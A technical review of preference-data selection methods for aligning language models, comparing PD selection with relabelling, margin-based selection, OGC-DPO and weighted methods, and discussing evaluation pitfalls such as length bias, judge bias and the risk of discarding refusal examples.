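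Pairs from the middle of the PD ranking did surprisingly well, scoring 1.22 at a 40% budget, almost the same as the lowest-PD pairs. This is partly because the two subsets overlap: a quarter of the pairs in the middle 40% are also in the lowest 40%. At a 30% budget the subsets share no pairs, and the middle pairs still scored 1.13, about halfway between the random subset and the lowest-PD pairs. Avoiding the most disputed pairs therefore seems to account for a good part of the gain, and finding the pairs with the strongest agreement for the rest. The exact split is uncertain because these win scores don't control for length.

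### Sales scripts for Taobao Live

The Taobao Live experiment is closer to how a developer would use the method, because each pair of sales scripts for live shopping hosts actually has only one label. These win scores are measured against the starting model, so a score of 1 means no improvement.

| Training pairs | 30% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | – | – | 1.33 |
| Random | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.32 | – |
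| Highest PD | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.93 | – |
| Middle PD | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.37 | – |
| Lowest PD | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.53 | – |

PD selection beat the full data at every budget and did best with half the pairs. A random 40% also scored slightly higher than the full data, which suggests that differences of 0.04 mean little here. The 0.20 gap between 1.53 and 1.33 is more convincing, though Zhang and colleagues don't report a spread or a length-controlled score for it.

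Zhang and colleagues chose the four aspects to be compatible, and aspects that conflict severely would be a harder test. A script that exaggerates a product may be more expressive but less truthful, and a single win score doesn't show which of the two improved. The experiment also has no data on whether hosts preferred the scripts or sold more with them.

### What the experiments don't cover

The biggest gap is that both evaluations give one overall result instead of a separate score for each aspect, even though the method exists because aspects disagree. For the win score, the judge rates "the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of an answer with one number. That list omits honesty and instruction following, two of the four UltraFeedback aspects, so PD selection could have made the model less honest without lowering its win score.

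Neither the sales scripts nor the two public datasets cover harmlessness. A selection rule that works when most conflicting labels are mistakes could remove the examples that teach a model when to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues also built the pairs in a way that makes PD's task easier. One response in each pair has the best mean rating for its prompt, so when an aspect label opposes it, the labels for the other aspects usually outweigh that label. If both responses were chosen at random, or if both were good in different ways, the aspects would split more evenly and give PD a weaker signal. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 alone also supplied the ratings on all four aspects. Those ratings may therefore share the same biases, which would help a proxy trained on one part of the data to score the rest. Ratings from separate teams of annotators might agree less.

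No people judged the answers in any of these experiments, and the models used as judges have their own biases. GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback responses and its successor GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval answers, so a model could score well by matching GPT-4's style. Qwen2-Max, from a different developer, also favoured the selected subset, which eases this concern. The Taobao experiment has a similar problem, because a Qwen model produced the labels and, apparently, a Qwen model also judged the answers.

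Both models are small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handled the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness better. Conflicting labels may therefore harm a larger model less, and removing them may bring a smaller gain.

### Evidence from other groups

Zhang and colleagues presented PD selection at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Their code is in the supplementary materials, although they warn that it takes some effort to set up. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, but related work gives partial support.

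It is not unusual for a subset to beat the full data. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO on 10% of the UltraFeedback prompts gave better results than DPO on the whole dataset. The selected prompts had the highest preference variance, a measure of how much the estimated preferences differ among pairs of responses to the same prompt. This selection rule doesn't measure conflict between aspects, so when a low-conflict subset beats the full data, that alone doesn't show that removing conflict caused the improvement.

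In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing agreement between aspects. They had Mistral-7B write four answers to each of 13,559 prompts, and used three copies of a small Qwen model to score every answer from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. An answer counted as good if all three scores were at least 7 and as bad if all were at most 4. These thresholds and a limit on the variance of the scores left 1,871 of the 54,236 answers. They then trained the model with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. MT-Bench has a judge model grade conversations from 1 to 10, and IFEval uses fixed rules to check whether answers follow instructions.

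| Training | Examples | MT-Bench | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.41 | 52.7 |
| KTO on UltraFeedback | 20,000 | 7.25 | 54.0 |
| KTO on random answers | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8 |
| KTO on agreed answers | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3 |

The results are averages over four seeds. Training on the agreed answers scored 0.40 higher on MT-Bench than training on the random ones, while the scores varied by only 0.05 and 0.11 between seeds. This is good evidence that the filter helps this model. However, the 20,000 UltraFeedback examples contain other models' answers, so the experiment doesn't compare a subset with its own full dataset.

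The average MT-Bench score rose slightly, but the maths score fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness scores penalised long derivations, or that too few maths prompts survived the filter. With a stronger starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, the method did not improve the MT-Bench score. The described filter is also hard to reconcile with one of the ablations. Removing the variance limit of 2.5 more than doubled the number of accepted answers, even though three scores between 7 and 10, or between 1 and 4, can hardly exceed that limit.

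*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for online DPO, in which the model generates new responses during training and a judge labels some of the pairs. Choosing prompts on which the model was uncertain, and then pairs with a large gap in implicit reward, gave no consistent advantage over choosing at random, and made each cycle of selection and training about 20 times slower. This method chooses which pairs to label and ignores conflict between aspects, so the result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, but it does show why a selection method needs a random baseline.

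### A fair test

A developer who wants to know whether a subset can replace the full data needs a stricter comparison than any of these studies provides.

| Requirement | In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A score for each aspect, including the worst | one overall score |
| Length control | on AlpacaEval 2 only |
| A random subset of equal size | included |
| Several seeds | one result per setting |
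| Equal training steps | equal to the random subset, but not to the full data |
| A check on general abilities | none |

Each aspect needs its own score because a model can be better on average and still be worse on one aspect. Suppose a judge compares a model trained on the subset with a model trained on the full data, on each aspect separately. The subset model wins 58% of the comparisons on instruction following, 56% on truthfulness, 59% on helpfulness and 43% on honesty. Its average win rate is 54%, but it is clearly worse on honesty, so a developer who needs all four aspects should not accept the subset.

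"Matching" also needs a definition before the test begins. One option is to set the largest acceptable loss on any aspect, say 2 points, and accept the subset only if the 95% confidence interval for the win rate on every aspect stays above 48%. For win rates near 50%, an interval of plus or minus 2 points takes about 2,400 prompts per aspect. With 805 prompts, the interval is plus or minus 3.5 points, so a result that is "not significantly different" from the full data may only mean that the test was too small to detect a loss that matters.

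Each aspect score also needs length control, since judges may favor long answers more when scoring helpfulness than when scoring honesty. The developer can fit the judge's verdicts with a model that includes the difference in length between the two answers, as AlpacaEval 2 does, or report results separately for prompts where the answers have similar lengths.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between runs. If results with different seeds have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1. PD selection's 1.4-point lead over DFPO for Llama on UltraFeedback could then easily be due to chance. Averaging four runs of each method would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 1.1. Some settings need many more runs. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness on random pairs, its average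 accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.55 points with one judge, with a standard deviation of 15.90, because only some runs collapsed.

The number of training steps is the hardest thing to equalise. One pass over all the pairs takes more than three times as many steps as one pass over 30% of them. If the full-data model has trained for too long, a model trained on a subset can score higher just because it stopped sooner. A random subset partly controls for this because it takes the same number of steps as the selected one. A more complete test would also train on the selected subset for just over three passes. It would stop a full-data run after as many steps as one pass over the subset takes, with a learning-rate schedule planned for that length. It would then compare the best subset model with the best full-data model, choosing both on separate validation prompts.

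The budget should also be chosen using those validation prompts. Zhang and colleagues report Llama's main results at 30% for UltraFeedback and 50% for HelpSteer, which are also the budgets where Llama's win scores are highest. Choosing the best of several results on the test prompts makes a method look better than it is, though here even the smallest budget matched the full data on the win score.

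Finally, the test should include tasks that the preference labels don't cover. When Oh and colleagues trained models with a weak judge, win rates were above 90%, but accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Maths, coding and factual questions with checkable answers would reveal a loss like this, and scores by topic would show whether it comes from prompts that the selection removed.

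## How much of the gain comes from removing conflict?

A pair with a strongly negative PD usually has a winner that is better on every aspect. PD selection therefore keeps pairs that are both free of conflict and easy to judge, and either property could explain why the subset beat the full data. Results from the other baselines that Zhang and colleagues ran help to separate these explanations, as do results from methods that select pairs using a single overall label instead of separate aspects.

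### Correcting labels instead of dropping pairs

A developer with ratings on every aspect can remove the contradictory labels and still train on every pair. Zhang and colleagues did this by relabelling each pair with the mean of its aspect ratings. The aspect ratings for a relabelled pair may still conflict, as they do in the laptop example, but all the labels follow one standard.

The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent. The subsets contain half the pairs for HelpSteer and 30% for UltraFeedback (probably 40% for Qwen).

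| Model and data | All pairs, aspect labels | All pairs, mean labels | Subset, single reward model | Subset, PD from ratings | Subset, PD from proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback, 10% conflict | 21.14 | 22.21 | 23.34 | 25.38 | 26.11 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback, 30% conflict | 16.44 | 22.21 | 21.76 | 24.96 | 24.71 |
| Llama, HelpSteer | 9.97 | 9.55 | 10.46 | 12.41 | 12.13 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 15.60 | 15.74 | 18.06 | 17.03 | 22.17 |
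| Qwen, HelpSteer | 10.63 | 12.19 | 10.98 | 12.73 | 12.98 |

At 10% conflict, relabelling raised Llama's win rate on UltraFeedback by 1.1 points, about a fifth of the 5.0 points that PD selection gained. At 30% conflict, it raised the rate by 5.8 points, or 70% of PD selection's 8.3. This fits the earlier calculation for opposed labels. If the model can't tell the pairs apart, the best margin is 2.20 in the right direction when 10% of the labels are wrong, and 0.85 when 30% are.

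The other rows are less regular. Relabelling lowered the win rate slightly for Llama on HelpSteer and hardly changed it for Qwen on UltraFeedback, but it produced two thirds of the gain for Qwen on HelpSteer. With 805 prompts, the difference between two win rates near 20% has a standard error of about 2 points if the results are independent. Only the gain at 30% conflict is clearly larger than this standard error.

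Zhang and colleagues also relabelled the pairs using the dataset's overall rating. If that rating is correct, the new labels should contain no conflict under their definition. Yet in pairwise comparisons, the judge preferred the models trained on the conflicting aspect labels in all four combinations of model and dataset, with win scores between 1.02 and 1.15. The overall ratings are probably noisy themselves. Cui and colleagues likewise found that UltraFeedback's mean ratings predicted human choices slightly better than its overall ratings.

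The fairest comparison is between mean labels and PD computed from ratings, because both use the same information and neither needs a proxy. PD selection did better in all five rows, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. The labels can't explain this difference. If the labelled aspect favours the winner and PD is negative, the sum of all the rating gaps is positive, so the mean favours the same response, and relabelling a subset of such pairs by the mean would not change their labels.

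The remaining possible explanations are the choice of pairs and the shorter training run. At 10% conflict, shorter training alone probably explains little, because training on a random 30% of the pairs did slightly worse than training on all of them. At 30% conflict, the random subset did better than the full data, perhaps because training stopped before the model fitted the wrong labels, but relabelling also removes that problem.

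Dividing the gain into fixed shares would be misleading, because the shares depend on whether relabelling or selection comes first. If a developer relabels first, relabelling accounts for a fifth of Llama's gain at 10% conflict and selection for the rest. If the developer selects first, relabelling adds nothing because the subset already has the right labels.

### One reward model for all aspects

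Zhang and colleagues also trained a single reward model on the pooled labels, without specifying which aspect each label referred to, and kept the pairs on which the model agreed most strongly with the label. On UltraFeedback, this gave Llama 44% of PD selection's gain at 10% conflict and 64% at 30% conflict. On HelpSteer, it gave only 23% of the gain for Llama and 15% for Qwen. Selection and training on UltraFeedback took 16.2 GPU-hours with the single model, compared with 18.6 for PD selection.

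This baseline still filters out some conflict, even though it doesn't use the names of the aspects. A model trained on labels from randomly drawn aspects learns what most of the labels favour, so it gives a low or negative reward gap to a label that goes against them. The baseline therefore removes many of the same pairs as PD.

Its lower win rate also has an explanation that has nothing to do with aspects. Zhang and colleagues corrected the PD proxies for length, but the subset chosen by the single reward model was strongly biased towards pairs with a longer winner. PD selection without length correction had the same bias, and it reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% at 10% conflict, slightly below the single model's 23.34%. The win scores at a 30% budget give the same picture:

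| Training data for Llama, UltraFeedback | 10% conflict | 20% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, mean labels | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Random 30% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Middle PD, 30% | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Single reward model, 30% | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Lowest PD, no length correction, 30% | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| Lowest PD, with length correction, 30% | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.21 |

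Without length correction, PD selection and the single reward model differ by at most 0.02. At budgets of 20%, 40% and 50% they differ by at most 0.04. So most of PD's lead over the single model in these runs may come from the length correction. A developer could also apply that correction to a single reward model, but the experiments don't include that run.

PD computed from ratings has no length correction, yet it beat the single model in four of the five rows of the first table, which is some evidence that the aspects matter. But this version of PD also uses ratings on several aspects for each response, while the single model learns from one label per pair, so the lead could come from better information about each pair rather than from the division into aspects.

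### Dropping the worst pairs or keeping the clearest

The pairs in the middle of the PD ranking offer another way to separate the two causes. If PD ranked the pairs perfectly, all the conflicting labels would be at the top. At a 30% budget, neither the middle subset nor the lowest-PD subset would then contain any, even at 30% conflict. The gain from random to middle pairs would come mostly from removing conflicting labels, and any further gain from middle to lowest-PD pairs would show how much the clearest pairs add.

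In the table, the first step adds 0.11, 0.14 and 0.16 to the win score as conflict rises from 10% to 30%, and the second adds 0.11, 0.06 and 0.05. Removing the worst labels accounts for about half of the advantage over a random subset when conflict is low and about three quarters when it is high. The spread across the five test sets is about 0.05, so the trend is only suggestive.

At a 50% budget, the middle and lowest-PD subsets share half their pairs. The middle subset replaces the clearest quarter of the dataset with pairs from just above the median. Both subsets score 1.22 at 10% conflict, and the middle subset scores 0.04 lower at 20% conflict and 0.02 lower at 30%. This suggests that with a large budget, a developer gains more by leaving out the most disputed pairs than by including the clearest ones.

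One problem with this interpretation is that the judge behind the win scores tends to favour longer answers, so a tie may hide a difference in quality.

The other problem is that PD can be near zero whether or not the aspects conflict. It is 0 when the gaps on the three other aspects are 0, +0.1 and −0.1, where the responses hardly differ, and also when they are 0, +0.7 and −0.7, where the aspects really disagree. The middle subset therefore still contains conflict between aspects, although its labels may mostly agree with the overall preference. The comparison is better evidence about wrong labels than about disagreement between aspects.

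### Selecting pairs by overall labels

If clear pairs are enough to produce the gain, selection should also work on datasets with one overall label per pair. Three studies tested this with DPO. Two kept the easy pairs, and the third kept the hard ones. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for 8B Llama models trained on versions of UltraFeedback. The studies used different starting models and settings, so the win rates are only comparable within each row.

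| Study | Pairs kept | Share kept | Subset | Full data | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is More* | largest combined reward margin | 10% | 19.53 | 17.32 | easy pairs |
| *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* | lowest validation loss | 50% | 24.9 | 18.2 | easy pairs |
| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* | smallest implicit reward gap | 10% | 18.41 | 18.44 | hard pairs |

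*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) starts with the effect of random label errors, which pull a reward model's estimates towards zero, just as opposed labels shrink the best margin on a pair. Pairs with a large margin are less likely to have a reversed label. Selecting them also pushes the estimates up, which offsets the shrinkage but can overcorrect without regularisation or early stopping.

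They combined two margins. The external margin is the reward gap from a public reward model. The implicit margin comes from a small Llama model trained with DPO on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, and measures how much more that model favours the winner than it did before training. Each margin $m_i$ becomes a rough probability $p_i$ that the label is right, by scaling it between a lower limit and an upper limit. The combined probability is

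$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

If the two sources give 0.9 and 0.6, the result is 0.93. If they give 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.5, so a pair needs support from both to rank highly. The formula multiplies the odds from each source, which is the same as adding their logarithms, so it has much the same form as PD, with sources of reward in place of aspects.

In the four main tests, training on a selected 10% of the pairs beat training on the full data by 1.4 to 4.1 points on the length-controlled win rate. In other tests, the gain was 8 points for a Mistral model but only 0.2 for a 14B Qwen model. For the Llama base model on UltraFeedback, a random 10% scored 12.33%, compared with 17.32% for the full data, so the gain there can't come from shorter training alone.

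Deng and colleagues ran a test similar to the one with the highest, middle and lowest PD. They trained a 3B Llama model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs at a time and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older model. The pairs with the largest external margin gave a win rate of 91.2%, those with a margin near zero gave 73.3%, and those with the most negative margin gave 25.8%. A random subset gave 82.9%, and the full data gave 81.0%. The results followed the same order as when PD selection was reversed, even though this test did not use aspects.

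The rule was less reliable on other data. On Anthropic's HH data, training on the pairs with the largest external margins did slightly worse than training on random pairs. On a summarisation dataset, the pairs with the largest implicit margins gave a win rate of 30.8%, compared with 46.5% for random pairs. Combining the margins gave good results on all three datasets, which is the main argument for using more than one source.

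Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured a pair's difficulty by how well a model predicts it without having trained on it. They split the data in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and recorded each model's loss on the other half. They did this for three different splits, averaged each pair's three losses, and trained the final model on the 50% of pairs with the lowest average. A low loss on a held-out pair means a large implicit margin, so this rule, like that of Deng and colleagues, favors pairs with large margins.

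The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama. These gains are probably larger than the effect of selection alone, because the figures for ordinary DPO come from an earlier paper, while Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own runs. In their more controlled comparison, which used the same training settings and three seeds, difficult pairs still lowered performance for all four models on both datasets. A reward model judged the responses in that comparison, and the win rate on UltraFeedback fell by an average of 9.4 points. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method also tends to favour longer responses.

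### Are the difficult pairs mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity, even when the labels are right. If so, selection could help without removing any errors or conflicts. To test whether wrong labels caused the harm, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a small, high-quality dataset, and performance didn't improve.

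Testing the hard pairs by reversing all their labels can rule out only a very high error rate, because the reversal could help only if more than half of the labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong.

In a second, more informative test on UltraFeedback, they reversed only the labels that a strong reward model marked as wrong. The length-controlled win rate rose by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than with selection. The gain from mean labels at 10% conflict was similarly small, and in both studies correcting labels helped less than dropping pairs. But a reward model misses some errors and introduces others, so the result doesn't show that the remaining labels were right.

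Their best evidence that capacity matters is that, when they trained Qwen models on pairs ordered from easy to hard, the 3B model did best after 64% of the data and the 14B model after 81%. A wrong label should be no more useful to a larger model, although a larger model may tolerate wrong labels better. Either way, the amount of data that works best for a 7B or 8B model may be too little for a larger one.

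Limited model capacity might also explain why PD selection beat mean labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some pairs are ambiguous or too hard for the model even when their labels are consistent. If they are right, part of PD's gain does not come from removing conflict, and a larger model would need less filtering.

### Why easy and hard pairs can both appear best

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* does the opposite, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap, on the theory that the model has most to learn where it is least certain. Training on this subset nearly matched training on the full data for UltraFeedback and SHP, a dataset of human preferences, and beat it by 1.1 and 2.4 points on two other datasets. The subset beat a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 points on all four. Each of those leads is smaller than the standard error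 for one comparison, though all four are in the same direction.

The theory is weaker than the results. The DPO gradient is larger when the margin is small, but the gaps come from a selector model that has already had preference training. The model being trained starts with a margin of 0 on every pair, so it initially weights hard and easy pairs equally. The theory also excludes negative gaps as undesirable, but the rule ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it selects any negative ones first. In tests by Deng and colleagues, training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins lowered the win rate on UltraFeedback to 37.0%.

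A likely reason for the disagreement is that the two selector models measure different things. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on a sample of the same dataset, so a negative margin means that a label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data. The other selector is a Llama model trained on different preference data, so a small or negative gap may mark a preference that it didn't learn from that data. Running both selectors on the same pairs would test this explanation.

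*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) describes a related conflict. Earlier work had found that selecting larger explicit margins improves training and that selecting smaller implicit margins does too, but the two rules can give opposite advice about the same pair. They are easier to reconcile if the explicit margin measures how clear the preference is and the implicit margin measures how much of it the model has already learned:

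| Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| large | large | clear preference that the model already has |
| large | small | clear preference that the model has yet to learn |
| near zero | large | a habit of the model, such as favouring long answers |
| negative | negative | probably a wrong label |

Both rules would choose the second kind of pair. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between external and implicit margins on UltraFeedback, so all four kinds are probably common. A developer who selects only by small implicit margin would collect both the second and fourth kinds, and would need an external score to tell them apart.

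*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* includes a baseline attributed to Gao and colleagues, which did worse than random pairs on UltraFeedback. This direct comparison doesn't settle the question either, because the baseline kept 10% of the pairs instead of 50%, and Gao and colleagues warn that keeping too small a share leaves only the simplest examples. The baseline is also described as selecting pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, which differs from their method.

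PD is closer to an explicit margin. It measures how clearly the other aspects favour the winner, not what the model has already learned. The model may therefore learn little from many of the pairs PD selects, which could be one reason why training on pairs from the middle of the ranking works so well.

### A test that would separate the causes

UltraFeedback's ratings make a cleaner experiment possible. A developer could match pairs by their average rating gap, so that agreed and disputed pairs are equally clear overall, and train on equal numbers of each. These invented groups show the idea:

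| Group | Gaps on four aspects | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 |
| Disputed | +2, +2, +1, −1 | 1 |
| Agreed and clearer | +3, +2, +2, +1 | 2 |

With mean labels, the first two groups both have the right winner and the same average gap, so any difference between the models trained on them would come from disagreement between aspects. Replacing the disputed group's mean labels with randomly drawn aspect labels would reverse about a quarter of them, and the drop in performance after retraining would measure the harm done by contradictory labels. Comparing the first group with the third would measure the benefit of clarity.

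All the runs should have the same number of steps, and the groups should have similar topics and similar differences in length. Adding a larger model would show whether the benefit of clarity shrinks as capacity grows, as the results of Gao and colleagues suggest.

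## When conflicting pairs are worth keeping

If most conflicts are labelling errors, a developer loses little by dropping pairs with a high PD. On a harmful request, however, the right response may be preferred only on harmlessness, and the same rule then removes a correct label.

### A refusal outvoted by the other aspects

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages without the partner noticing. One response refuses and the other gives working instructions. These invented scores run from 0 to 1:

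| Aspect | Refusal | Instructions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Truthfulness | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Harmlessness | 1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |

A harmlessness label marks the refusal as the preferred response. The gaps on the other three aspects are −0.9, −0.8 and 0, so the PD is +1.7 and selection drops the pair at any ordinary budget.

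The pair ranks better for selection when its label favors the harmful answer. The PD is only +0.2 with an instruction-following label and +0.1 with a helpfulness label. A 30% budget would probably exclude all three versions of the pair, but as the budget grows, the two that reward the harmful answer are included long before the one that rewards the refusal.

The PD score is correct for its objective, the average score across aspects, but that objective is wrong for this request because it ranks the instructions (0.725) above the refusal (0.55). If the developer gives harmlessness a weight above 0.36 and splits the rest equally, the refusal has the higher weighted average. The refusal also ranks higher under an objective based on the worst aspect, though barely, since its lowest score is 0.1 and the instructions' lowest is 0.

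Selection drops the pairs that are most distinctive of the outnumbered aspect. When a polite, correct answer beats a rude, wrong one, the harmlessness label agrees with the others and teaches the model nothing they wouldn't. The model learns when to refuse only from pairs whose harmlessness label conflicts with the others, and these pairs have the highest PD. If 700 of 1,000 harmlessness labels agree with the other aspects and 300 favor refusals that the other aspects rank lower, the subset can contain hundreds of harmlessness labels and no refusals. Counting the kept pairs by aspect wouldn't reveal this. A separate budget for harmlessness wouldn't prevent it, because selection would fill that budget with the agreed pairs first.

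Zhang and colleagues can reply that their method is meant for compatible aspects with noisy labels, and that they leave weighted and worst-aspect objectives to future work. The refusal example therefore doesn't contradict their results, but it limits their advice to discard high-PD pairs. Their experiments support that advice only for aspects like the ones they tested.

### Buying the labels that should change the model most

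Vu and colleagues start from the cost of labels. Their method, OGC-DPO (objective-conditioned gradient coverage DPO), treats each combination of a pair and an aspect as a separate query, so 3,000 pairs and two aspects give 6,000 possible queries. The developer can buy a helpfulness label for one pair and a harmlessness label for another.

The score of a query is the product of two factors:

$$u_k(z) = |q(z) - p_k(z)| \cdot \sqrt{\phi(z)^\top V_k^{-1} \phi(z)}$$

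In the first factor, $q$ is the current model's probability that the first response is preferred, and $p_k$ is an estimate of the probability that it is preferred on aspect $k$. A small add-on model for each aspect produces this estimate. All aspects share one gradient direction on a pair, so their expected updates differ only in the gap between $q$ and $p_k$.

The second factor measures novelty. The vector $\phi$ is the pair's gradient direction, compressed to 4,096 numbers and scaled to length 1, and the matrix $V_k$ records the directions of the labels already collected for aspect $k$. A direction unlike any of these has a novelty of 1. After ten labels in the same direction, each with a gap of 0.4 in the first factor, its novelty falls to 0.62. The method updates $V_k$ after every choice, which keeps it from using up the budget on near-copies of one pair, a safeguard that PD lacks.

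Conflicting pairs tend to score well under this rule. If the estimates for two aspects are 0.8 and 0.2, at least one gap is 0.3 or more, whatever the model prefers. When the aspects agree on a pair, the gaps can shrink to zero once the model has learned the preference. Vu and colleagues see this as an advantage of conflicting pairs, but the rule can also overrate them. At $q = 0.5$, both gaps are 0.3 even though buying both labels would push the model equally hard in opposite directions, and only the novelty factor lowers the score.

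OGC-DPO was tested with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B on PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, which have two, four and five aspects respectively. In each of six rounds, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and public reward models served as the annotators for 300 queries. The first round's queries were chosen at random, and their labels were also used to initialize the estimators. After each round, the model was trained on the new labels with a separate DPO loss for each aspect.

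Here are the results on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with choosing every query at random. The win rate is against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward for the better aspect can be calculated from the average and worst rewards.

| Model | Queries | Average reward | Worst aspect | Better aspect | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | random | 9.37 | 5.43 | 13.31 | 65.9 |
| | OGC-DPO | 10.72 | 6.74 | 14.70 | 70.0 |
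| Llama-3.2-3B | random | 8.27 | 3.79 | 12.75 | 66.5 |
| | OGC-DPO | 8.71 | 7.66 | 9.76 | 76.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | random | 9.42 | 8.54 | 10.30 | 58.7 |
| | OGC-DPO | 9.66 | 9.13 | 10.19 | 59.3 |

For Qwen, choosing the queries raised the rewards for both the worst and the better aspects. For Llama, it doubled the worst aspect's reward but lowered the better aspect's by 3 points, so most of the gain was in balance between the two. Gemma's rewards changed little. The same reward models labelled the training pairs and scored the final answers, which favours any method that quickly learns to produce answers those models score highly, though the win rates come from a separate judge.

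The gains on the other two datasets were small. Average reward rose by 0.24 to 0.65 on UltraFeedback and by 0.09 to 0.29 on HelpSteer, with scores between about 68 and 80. The way the labels were generated may explain this. Vu and colleagues drew each label at random, with a probability given by the logistic function of the raw score difference. Raw scores on PKU-SafeRLHF often differ by several points, but on the other two datasets they mostly lie between 0 and 1, and the published figures are these scores multiplied by 100. A published difference of 5 is therefore a raw difference of 0.05, so the label favours the better response only 51% of the time.

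One of the paper's examples asks which is clothing, a banana or a cabbage. The answer "Banana is clothing" scores 16 for instruction following and the correct answer scores 81, yet the wrong answer would be labeled as preferred 34% of the time. If the code follows this description, the labels on these two datasets were too noisy to be much use for evaluating any selection method. But the trained models won about 60% of comparisons with the starting model, so the labels may have been less noisy than the description implies.

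### Excluding the conflicting pairs

To test whether conflicts should be avoided, Vu and colleagues ran a version of OGC-DPO that skipped every pair on which the reward models for any two aspects disagreed. It used the same number of labels, all on the remaining pairs. Average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The largest drops were for Qwen and Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, with smaller drops on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. If excluding conflicting pairs made no difference and the nine results were independent, the chance of all nine falling would be 1 in 512.

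When conflicting pairs were not excluded, they made up 50% to 60% of the pairs selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29% to 44% on UltraFeedback and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer. Some of the drop after excluding them could therefore come from having fewer and less varied pairs to choose from. A control that removed the same number of pairs at random would separate this effect from the effect of losing the conflicting pairs themselves, but Vu and colleagues do not report one.

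The excluded pairs also differ from those that PD selection would drop. With five aspects, a tiny disagreement on verbosity is enough to exclude a pair, even if its PD is strongly negative. With two aspects, the rules nearly coincide, because PD is minus the gap on the other aspect, and a positive PD means a conflict whenever the label is right about its own aspect. PKU-SafeRLHF, which has two aspects, is the closest of the three datasets to a test of the reasoning behind PD on a real trade-off, and exclusion did the most harm there.

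Vu and colleagues distinguish informative conflicts from uninformative ones. In one example, a user wants to make a phishing website more sophisticated. One response refuses with a warning, and the other refuses but offers to help build a legitimate site. The offer makes the second response score 16.87 points higher on helpfulness and 6.19 points lower on harmlessness. On another prompt, one of two bare refusals scores 1.98 points higher on helpfulness and 2.62 points lower on harmlessness, mostly because of phrasing. A model could learn something from the first pair but probably not from the second.

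PD puts these two pairs in the wrong order. With harmlessness labels, and before any scaling, the phishing pair has a PD of +16.87 and the pair of bare refusals has +1.98, so selection drops the phishing pair first, even though it is the informative one. OGC-DPO doesn't separate them reliably either. Accurate estimators would give the first of the two bare refusals an 88% probability of being preferred for helpfulness and 7% for harmlessness, which looks like strong disagreement between the aspects. Requiring a minimum gap on each aspect would remove pairs like the bare refusals more directly, provided the developer sets it on a scale that suits each reward model.

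### Training on conflicting pairs with weights

MODPO, the oldest of the methods that keep conflicting pairs, can give an outnumbered aspect more weight. If a developer gives harmlessness a weight of 0.7 and each of the other three aspects 0.1, the ideal margin for the private-messages pair is $0.7 - 0.1 \times 1.7$, or 0.53, so the pair correctly trains the model to prefer the refusal. However, MODPO needs reward models for the other aspects and a new training run for each choice of weights.

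Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, avoid the reward models with a method called RACO. At every training step, RACO computes a separate DPO gradient for each aspect and sums the gradients using the developer's weights. It then computes a correction from the mixture of the same gradients that most helps the worst-off aspect. The correction's length is a fixed fraction $c$ of the weighted sum's length.

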